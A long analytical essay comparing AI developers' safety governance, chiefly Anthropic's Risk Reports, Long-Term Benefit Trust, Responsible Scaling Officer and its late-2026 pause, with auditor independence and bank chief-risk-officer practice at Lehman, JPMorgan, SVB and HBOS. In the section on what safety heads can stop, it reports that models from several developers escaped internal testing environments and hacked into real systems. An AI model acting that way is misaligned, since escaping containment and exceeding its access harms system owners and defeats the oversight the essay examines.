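A missing check is also easier to notice in financial reporting than in Risk Reports. An annual report without an auditor's opinion is incomplete, and the SEC will not accept it. For Risk Reports, Sharma suggests that investors ask who makes sure the company has the required approvals before it goes ahead, since the people who would seek an approval first decide whether they need one.

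Enforcement also differs. An investor who buys any number of shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the offering document. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can enforce the LTBT's founding agreement only if they hold at least 10 percent of a defined pool of votes, have held them for a year, and keep them until the lawsuit ends. According to Zinner, Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company's stock and Google 13.4 percent, but their non-voting Class N shares would probably not count toward the 10 percent. The company, the voting trustees and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement.

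The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because its Risk Reports address questions that nobody has yet standardised, and it publishes more about them than accounting law would require. A detailed report measured against a company's own standard can still be more informative than a bare statement that the company passed someone else's test.

The same problem appears in how the company measures its public benefit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its stated mission. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought its governance documents gave it wide leeway in measuring that benefit. Delaware law lets a company's directors choose the standards for its public benefit reports, whereas the model law that many other states follow requires a standard from an independent third party. In its 2026 Public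 Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assessed its progress on five goals, one of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. The LTBT contributed a closing commentary. Nobody gave an opinion like an auditor's, and it is hard to see what standard such an opinion could have used.

AI developers could borrow a control framework more easily than an accounting standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, came from a body that consults widely, much as Rule 13a-15(c) requires, and an outside firm certified Anthropic against it in January 2025. Like COSO's framework, it deals with process. But COSO's principles serve an outcome that others define, accounts that comply with accounting standards, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives for AI. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer has sound procedures for pursuing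 a goal but have no basis for objecting that the goal is too modest.

Listing does give outsiders one new way to hold a company to its safety claims. Anthropic's offering document describes how a specialist team analyses each model's usefulness to cyberattackers before release. If the company repeats a statement like that in an annual report, its chief executive must certify that the report contains no material falsehood. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. These rules cover false statements about what a company does, so a company can still have a weak safeguard, or weaken one, as long as it describes the safeguard accurately and reports any change.

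Financial disclosures can also help outsiders judge whether a company can afford to keep a safety promise. Sharma proposes that boards ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments due in the year after September 30 at about $70.7 billion, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days if spread evenly. The company could cover this from the $117 billion it raised, and it would still earn money from existing models, so a shortage of cash would be a poor excuse for refusing such a delay. The risk of missing a forecast that investors had relied on might be a more powerful reason to refuse.

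### The trustee who joined the company

Section 206 is relevant to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the LTBT to Anthropic's management. Anthropic says he had been a trustee only since January 2026, and it announced his new job on August 4. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026).

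Cooling-off rules guard against two problems. An auditor who hopes for a job with a client may go easy on it. After the auditor takes the job, former colleagues may trust the new executive too readily, and the executive knows where they tend not to look. How often this happens is uncertain. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies employing former partners of their audit firm used more of the accounting adjustments that can make profits look better. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such effect.

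A literal copy of section 206 would not work for the LTBT. The section lets the employee take the job but makes the audit firm give up the client for a year, so the company hires another firm. Anthropic has only one Trust, and suspending it for a year would remove the check that the rule was meant to protect. The waiting period would have to apply to the trustee instead, as it already does under American law for senior examiners of large banks, who must wait a year before working for a bank they have recently examined. Under a similar rule, Cuéllar could not have joined Anthropic before August 2027.

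There are fair arguments against applying such a rule here. Section 206 covers only jobs responsible for financial reporting, and the equivalent would be a job responsible for Risk Reports or the RSP, but Cuéllar runs policy and government relations. He was a trustee for only about seven months, and nothing public suggests that he favoured management in that time. A one-year ban might also discourage good candidates from joining a body that, as Kahn reported, had two of its five seats open as recently as October.

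But trustees have broader powers than auditors. They help decide who sits on the board, so a hope of future employment could affect their treatment of almost any executive. They hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Ben Bernanke joined them in July, but that doesn't remove the incentive of a future salary. According to Zinner, they serve renewable one-year terms, so they may often think about what to do next. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

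The LTBT could easily adopt a less burdensome safeguard from the accounting profession, whose ethics code requires an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to tell the firm and leave the audit at once. The LTBT could likewise require a trustee to tell the other trustees as soon as job talks with Anthropic began, and to stop taking part in decisions about directors or Risk Reports. If Anthropic also published the date the talks started, outsiders could check which decisions the trustee had joined after that date. A one-year wait for jobs that involve the RSP would then cover the most serious conflicts, while leaving former trustees free to take other jobs at the company.

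## Bank chief risk officers: reporting lines and the power to stop

A bank's chief risk officer (CRO) examines both the bank's existing business and proposed business that it can still refuse, whereas an outside auditor examines a company's accounts after the business they record is done. The CRO is therefore the closest corporate equivalent to a safety officer who has to decide whether a model is fit for release.

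### What a CRO does with a large trade

Suppose a bank's trading desk wants to buy $2 billion of corporate bonds. Software checks most trades against limits that the risk department monitors, so they never reach the chief risk officer (CRO), but this one is large enough to need individual approval.

The risk team first estimates how much the bank could lose. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a position should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If the bonds' price typically moves by 0.5 percent a day, the usual daily gain or loss is $10 million. Assuming price changes follow a bell curve, value at risk is 2.33 times that, or about $23 million. The desk's existing positions already have a value at risk of $40 million, and its limit is $60 million.

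The two figures add up to $63 million, which is over the limit, but the bonds and the desk's other holdings will not always lose money on the same days. If they moved independently, the combined figure would be the square root of 40² + 23², or about $46 million. The trade breaks the limit only if the correlation between the bonds and the other holdings is above roughly 0.8. Whoever estimates the correlation therefore decides whether the trade is allowed, which is a good reason to give that job to the risk team and not to the desk.

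The team also runs a stress test, because value at risk does not show how bad the hundredth day could be. If a crisis like that of 2008 cut the bonds' price by 15 percent, the bank would lose $300 million. Suppose the bank limits the stress-test loss on any single position to $250 million. The CRO could refuse the trade, approve a smaller one (a $1.6 billion purchase would lose $240 million), or take the desk's request for an exception to a committee of senior executives or directors.

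### Reporting lines in the rules

Section 252.33 of the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer (CRO) who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The CRO must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management, and the CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. Reporting to the chief executive keeps the CRO involved in daily decisions, and reporting to the committee lets the CRO raise concerns with the board if the chief executive will not listen. But the rule does not require the committee to approve the CRO's dismissal. The requirement to have a CRO also does not guarantee that the post is filled. Silicon Valley Bank went without a CRO for about eight months in 2022.

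The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, goes further in its "heightened standards" of 2014. The board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and yearly pay of the head of risk management, and no executive from a business line may oversee the risk department. The department should also tell the board about significant cases in which its assessment of a risk differs from the chief executive's. This makes it easier for an officer to report a disagreement, because doing so follows a standing instruction and isn't a personal decision to go over the chief executive's head. The standards originally covered banks with $50 billion or more in assets. In December 2025 the agency proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would leave only a handful of banks covered.

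The Basel Committee has included safeguards on a CRO's removal and access to the board since at least its 2010 principles, and it kept them in the 2015 version. In that version, the Committee also advises against "dual hatting", in which the CRO is also the chief operating officer, chief financial officer or head of audit, and against making the CRO responsible for any business that earns revenue. Jared Kaplan's two posts at Anthropic, chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), would be hard to reconcile with this advice.

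In Britain, a new CRO cannot start work at a bank until the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has approved the candidate as fit for the post, with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority. The current regime, which replaced a weaker one in 2016, also makes a named outside director responsible for protecting the risk department's independence. Prior approval stops a chief executive from filling the post with someone plainly unqualified, but a regulator can judge candidates for an AI developer only if it knows what makes one qualified.

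None of these rules gives the CRO a veto over a trade. Each bank decides for itself how much power to delegate.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, and had access to its audit committee. In 2004 his team examined the bank's sales operations, and he warned that its sales culture had outgrown its controls. Moore later told Parliament that he had urged the board to slow down, and that the finance director had kept this from being properly recorded in the minutes.

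The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed Moore late that year in what the bank presented as a reorganisation. According to Moore, the new head of risk came from the sales side and had never run a risk function. Moore brought a legal claim, which the bank settled on confidential terms, and he did not speak publicly until February 2009. By then HBOS had nearly collapsed, and Lloyds and British taxpayers had rescued it. Crosby rejected Moore's allegations, but the day after they became public he resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time.

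In 2005, HBOS had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate the allegations. KPMG, which was also the bank's outside auditor, did not uphold them, and the regulator accepted its findings. The regulator knew about the dispute, so the Basel Committee's advice that a bank discuss a removal with its supervisor might have changed little. Requiring board approval would have made the directors consider Moore's case before he left, but it would have saved his job only if they were willing to overrule Crosby.

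Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS, because his warnings were mainly about sales to ordinary customers and the largest losses came from lending to companies. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards gave a broader explanation in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), its report on the bank's failure. The risk department had lower status than the business divisions, and successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. Officers in that position can have little reason to use even a good reporting line.

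### Studies of CROs

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) of 372 American banks during the 2007–2008 crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board did less badly on both measures than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

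In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies for the years 1995 to 2010, based partly on the CRO's standing. A company scored higher if it had a CRO, if the CRO was an executive officer and one of the company's five best-paid executives, and if the CRO's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether the committee's independent members had banking experience. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and smaller losses on their shares' worst days.

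*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) provides contrary evidence. It followed 157 large American banks over roughly the same years and found that those that appointed CROs went on to hold more of the newer, riskier derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. The paper offers two explanations. Many CROs saw their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives looked attractive by that standard. Traders may also have policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for doing so.

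These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin asked whether a bank had created the post, while the other two studies mostly measured how senior the officer was or whom the officer reported to. A CRO with little power could make traders careless, while a powerful one restrains them. This explanation fits the evidence but is only a guess, because Ellul and Yerramilli's index also partly measures whether a bank has a CRO at all.

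All three studies have trouble separating the effect of a CRO from the reasons a bank had one. A bank that plans to expand its derivatives business might hire a CRO to reassure its supervisors. If its holdings then tripled, the data would show only an appointment followed by rapid growth, even if the holdings would have quadrupled without the CRO. The same problem can make CROs look more effective than they are. A cautious board may both give its CRO a direct reporting line and refuse risky loans, in which case the bank would have done well in the crisis with any reporting line.

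Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as a cautious tradition. But a change of leadership could still produce the same pattern, for example if a new chief executive raised the CRO's pay and sold the riskiest loans in the same year.

Shareholder returns are also a poor measure of losses that fall on other people, and a bank that taxpayers rescue can be a better investment than one they let fail. This is a serious limitation for an AI developer, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders. The studies give moderate support for making a safety officer senior and giving that person a direct line to the board, but none for assuming that creating the post is enough to reduce risk.

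### Advice, escalation, holds and vetoes

When a company announces that its safety officer "can stop a release", it might mean any of several things. These differ most clearly in what happens to the business while people disagree.

| Power | What the officer can do | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore | The business can go ahead |
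| Escalation | Take the dispute to someone more senior, up to the board | The business can go ahead unless a rule suspends it |
| Delaying hold | Suspend a decision for a set time or until someone meets a condition | The business waits, though a higher body may end the hold |
| Veto | Refuse | The business does not go ahead unless the officer relents or a higher body overrules the refusal |

Escalation alone does not stop the desk from trading before the risk committee meets. If the seller of the $2 billion of bonds wants an answer by four o'clock and the committee meets on Thursday, the desk can buy the bonds before the committee discusses them. Adding a hold solves this by making the desk wait for the committee.

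A hold also requires less certainty than a veto. To place a hold, the officer only has to show that a question is open and that the answer matters, while an officer who vetoes a profitable deal must defend the view that it is too dangerous. Tests of AI models often leave questions open, so an officer with only a veto may hesitate to use it.

### What AI safety heads can stop, and when

A developer takes on risk well before it releases a model. Someone can steal the model once it is trained, and the model can act inside the company's systems once staff start using it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, writes that last summer models from several developers escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. A veto over release would have come too late to prevent these incidents.

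On paper, Anthropic's RSO has close to a veto at every stage. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires the RSO's approval for "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but it does not define "relevant" and has no separate approval step for internal use. The 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model applies only once staff are using the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes a section on a review before internal deployment, so the company does have some procedure for this stage.

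OpenAI's arrangement has a stronger but narrower veto. The head of preparedness and the Safety Advisory Group can advise, and the board-level Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The committee's publicly described power applies to releases, so it offers less certain protection against a model that is dangerous during training or testing.

### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed several restraints, and some reports confused them. Johnson's article, for instance, says the six-week delay applies to a model's release, but the passage it quotes from Amodei's essay gives no date for resuming releases. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) distinguishes the measures. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and misuse classifiers are programs that screen requests and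 answers for dangerous content.

| Measure | What it stops | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sale of current models | When the misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Limit on internal use | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Limited use and testing | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model, planned for November | Smaller-scale research | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
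| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained frontier model to make future models more capable | Other uses of the model | 14 days after training |

In the terms used for banks, all four are delaying holds. They differ from a CRO's hold in that management placed them on itself.

Johnson and Rojas both describe the decisions as the company's, and neither mentions a board vote or a separate decision by Kaplan as RSO. The RSP did not require management to get the board's permission. The chief executive wanted the pause, so it does not show whether a safety officer at Anthropic could impose one on a reluctant chief executive.

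The RSP permitted the pause but does not seem to have required it. In April, Anthropic clarified in the policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. The policy explicitly commits Anthropic to delay in one situation, when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That commitment lasts only until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

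The standard that held up the releases also appears stricter than the written one. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises in its RSP to use classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. Amodei wrote that the current classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A company that goes beyond its own minimum deserves credit. But an auditor could not use a standard that consists of what management believes, and when the pause ends, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the classifiers have improved enough.

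Anthropic can end the pause without approval from any regulator or outside reviewer. Kaplan, as RSO, must approve the next release, so he could in principle prolong the pause by refusing. Whether the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must also approve depends on the company's reasons. Their approval should be compulsory if, for example, a rival releases a stronger model in January and Anthropic argues that holding back no longer makes anyone safer, but not if Anthropic finds that the classifiers are now good enough.

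Amodei proposes a defined administrative process through which the government could block both releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, rather than leaving such decisions to companies. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving the government this power, though he expects officials to face contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

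### What a hold costs when competitors continue

When a CRO refuses a trade, the bank loses the profit on that trade. If a rival bank makes the trade instead and it goes wrong, the rival takes most of the loss. A developer that holds back a model also loses business to rivals, but a rival's dangerous model can hurt the same public that the hold was meant to protect. The developer can therefore bear the full loss of business from a hold that prevents only part of the harm.

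*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price is poor evidence of how much a delay harms a company, especially as rumours had been circulating that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption. It does suggest that a listed company can announce a safety delay without an immediate fall in its share price.

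The delay to AI progress is probably much shorter than six weeks. Lifland's model gives a median delay of only two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities from the pretraining delay, because other research continues, though he thinks this is somewhat too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day waiting period throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures come from a model of events that have not happened, so the comparison between the measures is more useful than the exact numbers.

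Amodei recommends that legislation require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times what Anthropic is trying itself. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Fourteen days is certainly short as a brake on the whole field. But the pretraining delay is meant to give staff time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows its users' intentions and human values. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work, and whether the six weeks were worthwhile will depend mostly on what those people get done.

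Competitors may also follow. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. If both companies wait, each loses less ground to the other. But neither has promised to keep waiting if the other goes ahead, and other developers can carry on.

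According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. Cost alone is therefore a weak argument against giving a safety officer the power to impose a much shorter hold.

A developer's board could let a hired safety officer suspend a training run, a model's internal use or a release for 14 days. The independent directors would have to hear the dispute within that time. They could end the hold early or extend it, but would have to record their reasons. The officer would not need to prove that the model was dangerous, and the company would risk losing two weeks at a time instead of an entire product. To limit overuse, the board could require new evidence for a second hold on the same model. Moore's experience suggests that dismissing the officer should not end the hold.

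## When banks changed their own risk limits

A CRO who wants to stop a trade usually points to a limit that the trade would break. The bank sets many of these limits itself, based on its risk appetite. When it reaches one, it can cut its risk. It can also raise the limit, change how it measures the risk, or tolerate the breach, and then the limit no longer restrains it. Lehman Brothers, JPMorgan Chase and Silicon Valley Bank each did at least one of these three before suffering enormous losses.

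### How a bank sets and measures a limit

Lehman, an American investment bank, defined its risk appetite as the loss it could suffer and still make a minimal profit. The loss could come from falling prices, borrowers who failed to pay, or sudden events. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated Lehman's collapse for the bankruptcy court, gives this account in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010).

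Suppose a bank expects revenue of $10 billion and costs of $7 billion, and its board wants a profit of at least $1 billion even in a bad year. The bank can afford to lose $2 billion, so it sets its risk limit at that amount. If managers forecast revenue of $11 billion instead, with the same costs, the limit rises to $3 billion. Raising the revenue forecast by 10 percent therefore raises the limit by 50 percent, and the people making the forecast may be the ones who want to take the risk.

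Staff then estimate how much of this allowance the bank's positions use. Lehman did this every day, for each division and for the whole firm. Usage can rise without any new trade, because the same bonds are riskier in a volatile market. A breach is therefore a reason to look closely but does not prove that anyone behaved badly.

Lehman treated the limits on single business lines as fairly soft. A breach of the firm-wide limit had to go to a committee of the top executives, the CRO and the chief financial officer. Most of the staff interviewed for the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) thought this committee could grant a temporary exception or raise the limit. One thought the committee could only cut risk.

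### Lehman Brothers

In 2006 Lehman began investing more of its own money in property and company takeovers. Previously it had mostly sold such assets on to other investors. The new investments were harder to sell and used up more of its risk appetite, and Lehman raised its firm-wide risk limit three times to make room for them.

| Period | Firm-wide limit | How Lehman arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
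| Fiscal 2006 | $2.3 billion | The level before the new strategy took full effect |
| Fiscal 2007 | $3.3 billion | The CRO wanted $2.6–2.7 billion; a new formula also added several hundred million dollars |
| From September 7, 2007 | $3.5 billion | Management pointed to good results so far that year; the CRO expected revenue to slow |
| From December 3, 2007 | $4.0 billion | Lehman approved it on January 14, 2008 and backdated it; the previous year's assumptions would have given about $2.5 billion |

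Lehman based the last increase in its firm-wide risk limit on a 2008 revenue forecast of $21 billion, when outside analysts expected about $19.2 billion. It backdated the new limit, so its records showed no firm-wide breaches after December 3.

Lehman also left large risks out of its measurements. In May 2007 it committed to a joint purchase of Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings, for about $22 billion. The riskiest part of its share was a $2.3 billion stake that it hoped to resell quickly. Lehman normally counted a deal as soon as it made the commitment, but it left Archstone out of its risk figures for almost three months because the risk managers' first estimates had varied too much for them to trust. Those estimates may well have been unreliable, but leaving the deal out meant counting its risk as zero, which was certainly wrong. Adding Archstone in August raised the property group's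 measured risk from $689 million to $1.233 billion, against a limit of $720 million.

The firm's stress tests had a similar gap, because they excluded most of its property investments. When staff included these in an experimental test in 2008, the estimated loss was $13.4 billion, including $10.9 billion on positions that the regular tests left out.

Lehman had a separate limit on the possible loss from any single takeover loan, but stopped enforcing it in late 2006. In July 2007, staff proposed raising this limit from about $250 million to $400 million and leaving the risk of default out of the calculation, which would have halved the measured loss on every deal. The possible loss on the Harman takeover, for example, would have fallen from $692 million to $346 million. Of the 37 deals that Valukas lists as over the old limit, only nine would have been over the new one.

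In July 2007, Ian Lowitt, a senior executive at Lehman, worried about whether the bank could pay for everything it had promised to finance. "In case we ever forget; this is why one has concentration limits," he wrote to a colleague. In October, the executives' committee temporarily approved the bank's breach of its firm-wide risk limit, citing unusual market conditions. By October 15, Lehman was 22 percent over that limit.

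Madelyn Antoncic, the CRO, could argue against an increase but not prevent one. In 2006 and 2007 her department reported to the head of a business line, and its staff had little say in the Archstone decision. Antoncic told Valukas that she "hit the roof" on learning that the riskiest part of the deal was missing from the figures. In September 2007 Lehman announced that its chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, would replace her. Press reports said she had lost the post for opposing risky investments, but Valukas found no evidence linking the change to the breaches or to what the board was told about them. In any case, management had been overruling her since at least late 2006.

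The board heard about the breaches late. On September 11, 2007, O'Meara's presentation to the directors' risk committee showed Lehman within its limit, when it was $97 million over. In October he told the full board that usage had averaged $3.7 billion over the previous month, against the limit of $3.5 billion. He did not mention that usage had reached $4.269 billion that day. He had also removed the limit from the chart directors usually saw, because he preferred to explain the breach in person.

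Lehman had assured its regulator, the SEC, in writing that the firm could not exceed the limit "under any circumstances". The SEC received monthly risk figures, but when it also learned of the breach, it asked only whether the right people inside Lehman had been informed. Valukas testified that Lehman would not have bought into Archstone if it had kept to its limits.

### Why Lehman's directors were not liable

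Valukas looked for legal claims with enough credible evidence to put before a judge or jury. He found none against Lehman's directors or executives for exceeding the risk limits. The limits were internal tools, so the executives who could set them could also decide to exceed them.

Delaware courts presume that business decisions are sound if the people making them were informed, honest and trying to serve the company. To overcome that presumption, a plaintiff would have had to show that Lehman's executives were grossly negligent, which in practice means reckless or irrational. The executives had discussed Archstone for weeks and insisted on bringing in another bank to share the risk. They expected a profit, and being wrong about that was not enough to make them liable.

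The directors had still more protection, because Lehman's charter shielded them from liability for carelessness. A plaintiff would have needed to show bad faith, as in the Caremark cases on directors' oversight. The directors had received risk reports at every meeting, and Delaware law lets directors rely on such reports. Several told Valukas they would have liked to know how large the breaches were and how long they had lasted, though none said the information would have changed their views.

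### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on derivatives tied to corporate debt. A Senate subcommittee published a 300-page report on the affair in March 2013.

The London office had its own risk managers, and the bank's CRO had authority across the firm. In the first four months of 2012 the office broke its risk limits 330 times, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013). According to an account published by Common Dreams (2013), managers and risk staff routinely received reports of the breaches, but mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. The subcommittee found that by mid-April the portfolio had exceeded one limit on its sensitivity to credit markets by more than 1,000 percent.

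In January the portfolio also pushed the whole bank over its limit for value at risk. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's CRO approved a temporary increase in that limit from $125 million to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, which cut its own value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were just as risky as before.

The office's analysts had argued that the old model overstated risk, and the bank's model reviewers approved the new one. But the office was rushing to replace the old model because it had breached its risk limit, and the new model depended on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. JPMorgan's internal investigation later found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate went from 99 to 101, for instance, the formula recorded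 a change of 1 percent instead of 2 percent. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were.

Early in 2012, another of the bank's risk measures gave a much better warning, projecting that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss. A senior risk manager in the office, whose job was to challenge the traders, dismissed the figure as "garbage".

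JPMorgan also sent reports of the breaches to its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Mother Jones reported that officials there later told senators they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised its estimate of the investment office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. JPMorgan was large enough to absorb the losses and still make a profit for the year.

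### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank set a limit on how much a rise in rates would reduce its economic value, meaning the value of its assets minus the value of its deposits and other debts.

The result depends heavily on how long customers will leave their money, since cheap deposits are worth more to a bank when rates are high. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of deposits, so its economic value is $10 billion. If rates rise by one percentage point, assets that behave like four-year bonds lose about 4 percent, or $4 billion. If the deposits behave like two-year debt, the bank gains back about 2 percent of $90 billion, or $1.8 billion. The net loss of $2.2 billion is 22 percent of the bank's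 economic value.

If the bank assumes that deposits behave like three-year debt, the gain rises to $2.7 billion and the net loss falls to $1.3 billion, or 13 percent. This puts the bank back within a 15 percent limit, although it has sold no bonds.

In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank changed how it measured its risk by assuming that customers would keep their deposits longer. The Federal Reserve's review, published after the bank failed, found that the bank had been over its risk limit on and off since 2017. The bank based the new assumption on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The review considered this support poor because the deposits had grown too fast to provide much history. Interest rates had also begun rising the month before the change, and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money sooner.

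The bank also had no CRO from that time until a successor started in January 2023. An experienced CRO might have objected to the new assumption, but the vacancy does not explain the whole problem, because the bank had also broken the limit when it had a CRO. Federal Reserve examiners knew about the bank's interest-rate risk but did not formally criticise how it modelled that risk until November 2022. In March 2023 the bank sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed it.

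### Limits that a bank cannot rewrite

Regulators also set limits, and the most important is the minimum capital a bank must hold for the risks it takes. Under its agreement with the SEC, Lehman had to report if its capital ratio fell below 10 percent or was likely to. The ratio dropped from 18.2 percent in early 2006 to 10.5 percent in August 2007. Lehman's executives could not lower that threshold to 8 percent, as they could have with a limit they had set themselves.

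Lehman got relief anyway, because the SEC changed how it calculated the ratio. Valukas reports that this added several percentage points to Lehman's figure. A regulator can loosen a limit by changing the measurement, just as a bank can, but then the decision isn't the bank's.

Banks have also found ways to satisfy capital rules without becoming safer. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank typically needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary company, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities it held. Many banks therefore bought these securities, which were much riskier than their ratings implied. The rules later allowed Silicon Valley Bank, because of its size, to leave unrealised losses on its bonds out of its regulatory capital. At the end of 2022 it comfortably met its minimum, although counting the losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep would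 have wiped out nearly all of its shareholders' equity.

Lehman used an accounting device called Repo 105. Banks often borrow cash for a few days by handing over bonds and agreeing to buy them back. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the bonds stay on the bank's books. When Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, it recorded a sale instead. It then used the cash to pay off other debts, which made it look smaller and safer until it bought the bonds back after the quarter ended. In the second quarter of 2008, this removed about $50 billion from its books and lowered its reported leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, from 13.9 to 12.1. Lehman itself considered a change of 0.1 in that ratio material.

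Valukas did find credible claims here, against Lehman's chief executive, three of its chief financial officers and its outside auditor, Ernst & Young. He accepted that the transactions might not have been improper in themselves. The claims arose because Lehman had presented its lower leverage to investors as good news without disclosing how it had achieved it. He found no credible claim against the same executives for exceeding their own risk limits for months. The external standard gave outsiders a basis for holding someone responsible, though it did not stop Lehman from misleading people.

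### When a limit should move

A bank that never changed its limits would also make mistakes. A larger bank can usually afford larger losses, and a model can overstate risk as well as understate it. Strict limits can even make a crisis worse. If volatile markets push many banks over their limits on the same day and all of them have to sell, prices fall further and cause more breaches. Lehman's executives could reasonably say that market conditions caused part of their breach, and that selling property quickly would have meant heavy losses.

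One way to judge an increase is to compare it with the bank's ability to bear losses. Lehman's core capital grew by 26 percent between November 2006 and August 2007, while its firm-wide limit rose by 52 percent between fiscal 2006 and September 2007. The limit also depended on expected revenue, so it did not have to grow at exactly the same rate as capital, but growth twice as fast needs a very good explanation.

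A bank that reviews its limits every January has less room to pick a convenient moment than one that changes them during a breach. A change during a breach can still be right, so banning such changes would go too far. The bank could instead require approval from directors who have seen the size of the breach and heard the CRO's objections in person. If the bank needs time to sell assets, the directors could grant an exception with an end date and leave the limit unchanged. Lehman's backdated increase would have failed any such test, because a limit approved in January cannot control risk taken the previous December.

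Changes to a risk model are harder to judge, because directors see a lower number and may assume that the risk has fallen. JPMorgan could have run its old and new models side by side for three months and kept to the stricter result until independent staff had explained the difference. The board would then have seen both $132 million and $66 million, and the staff might have found the spreadsheet error while working out why the estimate had halved. An AI developer that revises a capability threshold could likewise publish how its latest model performs against the old one.

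Another useful test is whether the bank would have accepted equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. Silicon Valley Bank adopted a study that made its deposits look more stable just as rising rates were making them less stable. If a study of the same quality had shown that customers were about to leave, the bank would probably have asked for more data before cutting its risk.

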